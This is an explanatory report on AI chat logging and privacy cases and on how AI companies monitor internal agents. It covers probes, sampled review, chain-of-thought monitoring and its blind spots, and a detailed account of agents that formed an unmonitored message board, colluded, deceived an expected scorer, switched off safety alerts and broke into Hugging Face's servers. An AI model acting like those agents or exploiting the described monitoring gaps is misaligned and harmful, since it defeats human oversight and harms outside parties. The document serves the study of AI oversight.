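Two deadly cases show what can go wrong after a program flags a conversation. In the first, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that its moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company had neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

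If those figures are right, a program had read the record of his conversations while he was alive, but nobody used that record to step in. A complaint gives only one side's case, and no court has confirmed these numbers. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

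OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's but cannot read the teenager's conversations. If the software and a human reviewer both detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent, sharing only what is needed to keep the child safe. By April 2026, OpenAI was planning a similar feature for adults, who would nominate someone to contact.

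In the other case, OpenAI employees did read the conversations, after the company's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They banned the account in June 2025. According to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database, which cited the Wall Street Journal, staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police. They decided not to.

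On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school. Ten days later, OpenAI explained its decision not to make a referral in a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company had judged that the chats did not show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which it required for a referral.

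In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary revealed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's software for stopping banned users from coming back had failed, and the company discovered the account only after the police had released her name.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago", after consulting experts in mental health and policing. Reviewers now take into account that someone planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. She promised that OpenAI would set up a direct line to the Canadian police, get better at detecting returning users and regularly check its software's thresholds.

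The date of that change matters because, if OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found this one in time. Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the changes, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. But OpenAI had recorded the conversations, software had flagged them, and people had read them and been worried, so the failure was in deciding whom to tell.

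Canada's justice minister threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change its approach quickly (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for these, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province has since also sued, alleging negligence. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

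### Where a conversation can still be private

The most complete way to keep companies from storing a conversation with an AI is to download an open-weight model and run it on a home computer. The conversation stays on that computer, so the developer can't read or flag it, and the user has no account for the developer to close. The program may still save the chat to the user's disk, where a spouse or a police officer with a warrant could find it. The largest open-weight models also need far more memory than most home computers have, and a user who rents a bigger machine depends on the rental company's data policy.

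A service that stores nothing is easier to use but requires more trust. The text still passes through the company's computers in readable form, and the user usually cannot check that the company has discarded it. Even for a customer with zero retention, automated software may examine each request before the company discards it.

Encryption can reduce how much users have to trust the company, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a messaging app. A messaging app can deliver encrypted messages without the company being able to read them. An AI model has to process the words themselves, so something at the company's end must be able to decrypt them. Proton, a Swiss company, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that keeps no logs on its servers and encrypts saved chats so that only the user can open them. This protects the stored record, but the conversation itself still passes through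 Proton's machines.

Apple tried to protect data during processing as well with Private Cloud Compute (2024), which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. It designed the servers to erase each request after answering it and to prevent its own staff from seeing the data. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and a phone won't send data to a server running anything else. Users therefore don't have to rely only on Apple's promise, though they still have to trust the hardware and the researchers.

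A conversation with a model run at home is the closest modern equivalent of Yudkowsky's game, since one person talks to an AI and nobody else can read what it writes. But here the user already has the whole model, on a machine that is probably connected to the internet. Releasing the model therefore means making a smaller decision, such as letting it send emails or giving it a password, and the user can do that without asking anyone.

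### The argument over logging

People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege" that would give such conversations similar legal protection. The comparison has some merit, but a doctor's duty of confidentiality has exceptions. In many places, a therapist who believes a patient is about to kill someone may or must warn others. A privilege modelled on medicine would therefore not settle what OpenAI should have done about Tumbler Ridge.

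OpenAI has also defended its caution about calling the police. It says that unannounced officers at someone's door can cause distress, and that referring people too readily raises privacy concerns. The rarity of real threats supports this caution, because a company that reported every automated flag would send the police to many harmless people, such as novelists and worried parents. Supporters of monitoring can reply that nobody proposes to report every flag, and that human reviewers remove the false ones. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers had already examined the account and not dismissed the flag, so the dispute was about how certain they needed to be.

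A log kept for one purpose can be used for others, which is a harder objection for supporters of monitoring to answer. If a company stores chats to catch attackers, litigants, hackers and future governments could obtain them too. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, thought that paying customers might well move from OpenAI to companies whose retention policies the order could not override. Willison was concerned about customers, but the same risk may affect the people monitoring is supposed to protect. A teenager who expects to be reported may keep things from the chatbot, so they would not appear in the log.

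The safety side's best answer is that outsiders cannot find out how the AI behaved without the record. Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had written to their son by reading the conversations on his phone. If he had used a service that kept no record, they would have known far less and had little to show a court.

The same question came up over Van Rootselaar's chats, which OpenAI tried to keep sealed. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered their release with narrow redactions, including of advice about making weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge noted that the police had not asked for secrecy,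 that the province opposed it and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI had also not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

This is one ruling about a dead user whose chats had already appeared partly in the press, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a living person who objected. But it shows a weakness in letting companies argue for privacy on their users' behalf. ChatGPT's replies were central to the lawsuits, and OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting them sealed. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company also went to court in October to challenge the British Columbia privacy commissioner's demand for documents.

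The business systems described above are meant to satisfy both sides by keeping a record that programs can search but the AI company's staff cannot read. So far they are for organisations. A large bank can now negotiate over who holds its logs and who may open them, while a private individual can mostly just choose between settings the company has written. Extending the same design to the public would be awkward because flags would go only to the customer, who in Van Rootselaar's case was also the person being flagged.

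Privacy advocates can also argue that logging the big services will drive dangerous people to open-weight models at home, leaving the companies with everyone else's private conversations. Some will certainly switch, but convenience matters to people with bad intentions too. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT again from another account after the company had read her conversations and banned her.

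## How do AI companies use models to read what their agents do?

The monitoring described so far is mostly meant to catch customers who misuse a chatbot. AI companies also use agents for their own research, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says some of these agents have substantial access to tools, computing power and internal systems. An agent with that much access could do harm without persuading anyone to release it. The companies use other models to read most of what these agents do, as they do with customers' chats.

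### What the three companies have built

OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it was monitoring its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that the monitor read sessions after they had ended. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most capable models. The monitor checked the agent's reasoning and tool use for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or the company's rules, and passed suspicious cases to people.

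OpenAI reported that, over five months and tens of millions of sessions, its monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at the middle level, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Either serious misbehaviour was rare or the monitor missed it. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently. But this is weak evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees catch only the obvious cases, as the research institute GovAI noted in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

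OpenAI later paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company restored limited access after adding, among other things, a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of steps, since a single step, like a single chat message, may look harmless on its own.

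OpenAI expanded its monitoring much further after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity while it works.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
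3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read earlier transcripts and run code of its own in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records.

The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, in case they missed something. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs and from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

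In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This live detection is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July incident through its new monitors, because the company already knew what had happened when it ran the replay.

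In November, OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop an agent. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a service called Control Room, which gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job needs more output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ended the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that a monitor model watches all frontier training and can order a stop itself, so one model can stop another before a person reads the alert.

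In October, the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI (2026) compared the three companies' disclosures. It reported that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reached staff only during working hours, and that the company had switched these alerts off for internal Codex traffic. A model still read that traffic, but nobody would hear about a problem straight away.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with data up to 15 July, describes a slower system in which automated monitors read transcripts of internal use afterwards. These monitors are weaker models than the ones they monitor. A separate monitor searches training data for signs that a model has cheated to earn a reward.

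How much the monitors read depends on the kind of traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the 186-page document, gives the rates. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the output that includes reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, though without the prompts that led to it. Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts as well as output, but only for a sample:

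- 25% of the tool calls that could have a significant effect, when they come from common coding agents
- 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools
- 0.02% of everything else, and not consistently

A second stage then removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for Anthropic's AI control researchers to read.

These figures may already be out of date. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

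Google DeepMind has disclosed less about the monitoring it runs. In June it published a roadmap that treats agents as possible insider threats, much as a bank treats employees who can move money. The roadmap borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. It proposes judging a monitoring system by how much activity it covers, how much misbehaviour it detects and how quickly someone responds.

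According to Diario TI, a DeepMind prototype has reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after they were run. DeepMind then used it as the basis for a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. A DeepMind vice-president told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in use, but the company has not said which part.

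| System | Material | Timing | Reader | Who can stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Reasoning and tool use in internal coding sessions | After the session | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Nobody, because the session is over |
| OpenAI, October and November 2026 | Internal activity, reasoning, tool use and some network records | During the work, usually minutes behind | Probes, a reviewer model and an investigating agent | Staff, or a monitor acting through Control Room |
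| Anthropic, August 2026 | Transcripts of internal use, some of them only sampled | Afterwards | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | Nobody through this system, though separate controls block some actions |
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Coding agents' tasks and the work of Gemini Spark | Afterwards for the prototype, live for Gemini Spark | An AI model | No details of deployment |

### How much a small sample can catch

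Greenblatt's reasoning about reviewing 1% of an AI's actions also applies to much smaller samples. If a monitor reads a random share *r* of all transcripts, and *n* transcripts show an agent doing something bad, the chance that it reads none of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance that it reads at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At a reading rate of 0.2% (*r* = 0.002), the chance of reading at least one of 100 bad transcripts is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 1,000 bad transcripts, it rises to 86%.

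| Share of transcripts read | 1 bad transcript | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

The 5% row also applies to OpenAI's random sample. If the probes entirely miss a new kind of misbehaviour, the reviewer model has a 40% chance of receiving at least one of the first ten cases. By the hundredth case, it has almost certainly received one.

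These figures assume that the reader detects every bad transcript it reads. If it detects only half, the effect is the same as halving the sample. With a 0.2% sample, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad transcripts then falls from 86% to 63%.

Later filters can further reduce the chance of detection. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts (artificial examples of an agent misbehaving), but not how many of these get through the later filters to a human reviewer. If the filters wrongly discarded half of what the monitor correctly flagged, the chance would drop from 63% to 39%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer and the share of output they monitor for each type of use. An outsider would need both numbers to do this calculation properly.

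Some misbehaviour is common enough to show up in even a tiny sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, found severe cases of agents evading a monitor in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success about as often. If a company had a million sessions and 2% were bad, a 0.2% sample would include about 40 bad ones, enough to show that the company had a problem and roughly how large it was.

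For a single irreversible act, however, a 0.2% sample gives the monitor only a one in 500 chance of reading the transcript. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment mainly because of incidents in cyber-security tests, all of which happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

### A reader as capable as the agent

Only some of this is trusted monitoring in the strict sense, which requires a monitor that its developers judge too weak to be secretly working against them. OpenAI's March monitor was a frontier model, so if the company could not rule out scheming by its best agents, it could not rule out scheming by the monitor either. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the strict sense because its monitors are weaker than the models they watch. But a weaker model can still be capable of scheming, so Anthropic would need separate evidence to call Opus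 4.8 trusted.

A more capable monitor is better at understanding an agent's work. Suppose an agent makes three small changes, in different files, that are each harmless alone but together let an outsider log in without a password. A monitor as skilled as the agent is more likely than a weak one to detect their combined effect.

The disadvantage is that the model reading the transcript may share the agent's faults. Shlegeris's argument about correlated loyalties applies here, since two copies of a scheming model might hide each other's misbehavior. Even without scheming, they may share a bad habit. If a model has learned in training to treat deleting an inconvenient test as an acceptable way to finish a job, it may not flag another agent for doing the same.

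In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's March system, a commenter writing as one of the people who run it thought it currently made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models as monitors. One reason was that the misbehaviour they mostly saw was an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. OpenAI still reads every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

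This argument is reasonable if agents' bad goals are short-sighted. An agent that only wants to finish its own task has no reason to expect help from a monitor whose job is to find faults. The argument fails if the models share a longer-term goal, because the monitor might then protect the agent to further that goal. DeepMind's finding that most flagged events were misunderstandings or overzealousness fits the first, more reassuring case.

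The monitors' own reports cannot settle which view is right. A monitor that was colluding with the agents would also report a great deal of overzealousness and no conspiracy. Researchers can test whether a monitor flags synthetic attacks, but *How we measure alignment* warns that models are getting better at recognising tests. A scheming monitor could flag the synthetic attacks and ignore the real ones.

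Having an older model read every session as well offers some protection, since the older model may not share the newer one's goals. According to a reply in the same discussion, however, GPT-4 costs more per word processed than the GPT-5 series, which is among the cheapest OpenAI has ever made. The "mini" versions are cheaper still, but OpenAI makes them by training a small model on a large one's output. This process, called distillation, might pass on the large model's misalignment.

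Activation probes avoid part of this problem because they are simple classifiers that have no goals and cannot collude with anyone. They also use the model's internal activity, which may be harder for the model to disguise than its text. But like other classifiers, they may miss kinds of misbehaviour they were not trained to find.

### Reading the model's reasoning

All three companies rely heavily on reading chains of thought. If an agent deletes a file, the log of its actions won't show whether it did so because the file seemed to be a duplicate or to hide a mistake, but its chain of thought might.

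OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early demonstration in which a monitor read a frontier model's reasoning while the model trained on coding tasks. The frontier model often cheated and frequently wrote openly about it, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The monitor worked best when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the monitor was GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. The experiment was therefore closer to trusted monitoring than the system OpenAI was using a year later.

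The researchers also tried penalising the model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, but the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a chain of thought, even though the unedited text may be unfit to show customers.

AI companies appear to have taken seriously the risk that training a model against a monitor will teach it to evade the monitor. Anthropic says that it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data. When it added a classifier to its riskier training environments this summer, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

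It may be impossible to remove the pressure completely. OpenAI uses flags from its monitors during training to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is sensible, but if developers repeatedly abandon runs in which a monitor detects bad behaviour, the models they keep will include some whose bad behaviour the monitor could not detect. The effect is probably much weaker than that of penalising the model directly.

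OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before release.

A study from earlier in 2026 tested whether 13 models could control the text of their own reasoning when told to, and their success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. A model that usually fails at this would probably struggle to keep a secret plan out of its reasoning over hundreds of steps. But these results were for particular models, and the ability could improve.

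By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, was harder to monitor. According to Diario TI, the company believes that models like Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. DeepMind also warns in its roadmap that reading models' reasoning will no longer be enough if they learn to conceal it.

A chain of thought can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the monitor could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. This is probably because the model had written a justification for its actions and the monitor accepted it.

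In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, by contrast, access to the reasoning helped the monitor. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps when it openly describes wrongdoing and hurts when it rationalizes it. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when their results differ. It would have to pay for two readings and probably handle more false alarms.

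A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, unlike the one that saw only actions, is exposed to the agent's arguments and could be persuaded by them, even if the agent never addresses it directly. In this respect, it is in the same position as the gatekeeper of 2002.

### What it costs to read the logs

People can read very little of what agents do. OpenAI's 1,000 middle-level alerts over five months average about 46 a week, close to the 50 cases a week that Anthropic's researchers receive. Greenblatt had suggested that people might examine 0.1% of an AI's actions. Even counting whole sessions instead of actions, 0.1% of OpenAI's tens of millions of sessions would be tens of thousands of cases.

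Each case also takes time to review, because a long session may contain hundreds of steps and the reviewer has to work out what the user asked for and whether the agent had permission before deciding whether anything went wrong. OpenAI's investigating agents now do much of this work, which makes the human reviewer's job easier but means a model selects what the reviewer sees. According to METR, human review at Anthropic can lag days behind the event.

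Responding quickly to alerts also costs money, because work stops while someone checks. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted in August, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI halts the process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists slower training among the drawbacks of the company's new precautions. The rule still makes sense for dangerous work, because the agent stops if a busy reviewer does nothing.

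OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear industries use them, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

Failing to keep a log can also cause problems. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents to help. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its monitors did not cover the helper agents. One of the helpers deleted many jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered what was happening. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is points out that there is no record to check.

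A second failure at Anthropic turned out better because the transcripts survived. For eleven months, a wrong setting left about 50,000 outside workers giving feedback on Claude without the software that blocks dangerous biology questions. It also stopped the software from recording what it would have flagged. When Anthropic found the error in April 2026, it had a model search the stored transcripts. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

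Safeguards also limit what researchers can learn. OpenAI notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't see what the model would have done next. A company that wants to understand its agents' intentions therefore has some reason to let them continue, even though preventing damage requires stopping them early.

### Outside reviews

Most of what we know about these systems comes from the companies that run them. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from the companies' internal agents. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

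METR and Redwood Research then spent three weeks at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, and they found ways agents could have avoided it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the visit and says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

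The reviewers have not verified those fixes. They also worked under tight conditions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation sent one researcher, who used a device supplied by OpenAI that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep some weaknesses secret, since publishing them would help people exploit them. But readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement about which omissions matter.

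OpenAI has since promised more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company named four outside assessors in November. METR will examine monitoring and alignment in OpenAI's largest training run. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will consider whether some models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

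A case from October shows why Apollo's second question is worth asking. OpenAI disclosed that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts from a monitoring system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation".

In October, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" as a precaution, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. If METR is right, a more capable model could substantially increase the risk even if Anthropic's monitors worked as well as they do now.

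## What happened when OpenAI's agents used a channel that no one was watching?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cyber-security test without running its usual monitors on them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week later, after a security alert about its own systems.

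On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices, published their own detailed findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

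### From one note to a message board

The first note dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a request in an internal store of software packages that other agents also used. In its chain of thought, it considered asking other agents this way and added "but likely no". The next day, other agents found such notes, and over the following weeks they came to use the store as a message board.

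In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. According to OpenAI's technical report, security software raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to a cyber-security evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found that someone or something had taken control of it, and they rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The rebuild accidentally erased the message board. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered that agents were talking to each other.

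That explanation covers only the leaders. On-call staff had identified the board eight days before the investigation began, so security staff knew about it and either did not pass the information on or did not think it important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

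OpenAI resumed its cyber-security evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of its tasks may have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

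The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get clues about how the scoring worked.

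The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the answer. They could have submitted the one they already had. Some players of the AI-box game thought a gatekeeper would behave more carefully if he expected other people to read his transcript, but these agents expected something to read their transcripts and responded by trying to deceive it.

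Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied some private data. The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

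Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI's security software flagged unusual use of credentials on those systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own incident; the two companies had been investigating the same agents.

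### A record without a reader

The agents' conversation was private only because people were not reading it. The board was on OpenAI's own servers, and the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, in which they often described the cheating openly. So the company had at least three records of what the agents were doing.

| Record | Who or what read it at the time? | Could the reader stop the agents? |
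|---|---|---|
| Messages on the board | Other agents, though some staff noticed the earlier board in May and June | Staff could probably have stopped the June run, but saw no need |
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | Nobody, because the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on these evaluations | No |
| Security logs | Security software, which alerted staff | Yes, and staff began stopping the evaluation on 19 July |

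OpenAI was already monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It had also turned off some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full abilities. Turning off a filter that blocks dangerous requests makes sense for that purpose, but a monitor that only reads would not have affected the measurement unless it found something bad enough to justify stopping the test.

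OpenAI had also left unread the reasoning from an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. When it used models to search that reasoning after the incident, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. OpenAI had taught its models to work together using an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit into situations where they did not have the tool. If monitors had been looking for unauthorised communication during training, OpenAI might have known before July that the model tended to seek out other agents.

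### How the agents swayed one another

In the best example of persuasion on the board, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, reasoning that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that its instructions did not cover an outside company. Then another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and went ahead, calling the message "GO authorization" in its reasoning.

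The second agent had no authority to approve the attack. Its message gave no argument about whether the attack was right and did not answer the first agent's concern. Similarly, an office worker who doubts whether he may make a payment might accept an email saying "Approved, please send by noon" without asking whether the sender could approve it.

It is hard to know how much the message affected what the agent did. The agent was already inclined to run the code, and the message may only have given it an excuse. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which might explain why they treated requests from unfamiliar agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility, but investigating it was outside their remit.

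Still, agents on the board put pressure on one another in many ways. Some looked for agents that were running out of time and urged them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the others. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless somebody objected. It allowed only about 40 seconds, and nobody objected.

The agents also had trouble knowing who they were dealing with, because anyone could post under any name. One agent admitted it had posted as another by mistake and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

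Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help their "peers" and thought the research would be useful. We can't infer from this how a typical agent would respond, because most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board. Those that did were usually stuck on an impossible task and had already looked for a way to cheat.

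A few agents resisted. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and was firmly told no. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But refusing to join is much less useful than telling someone. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

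The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game had nobody to consult, while these agents had hundreds of other agents. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agent that asked the board for a second opinion was mostly asking copies of itself. No human took part in the conversation, so the agents did not have to persuade a gatekeeper who could refuse.

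### Six days to read 1,300 transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and a million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about six days to read a million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

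The investigators had six days in all. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. They also received a copy of the board, whose messages and files OpenAI's agents had split into about 1.2 million pieces. Even when they found the right part, the text was often hard to follow because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that other agents seemed to understand immediately.

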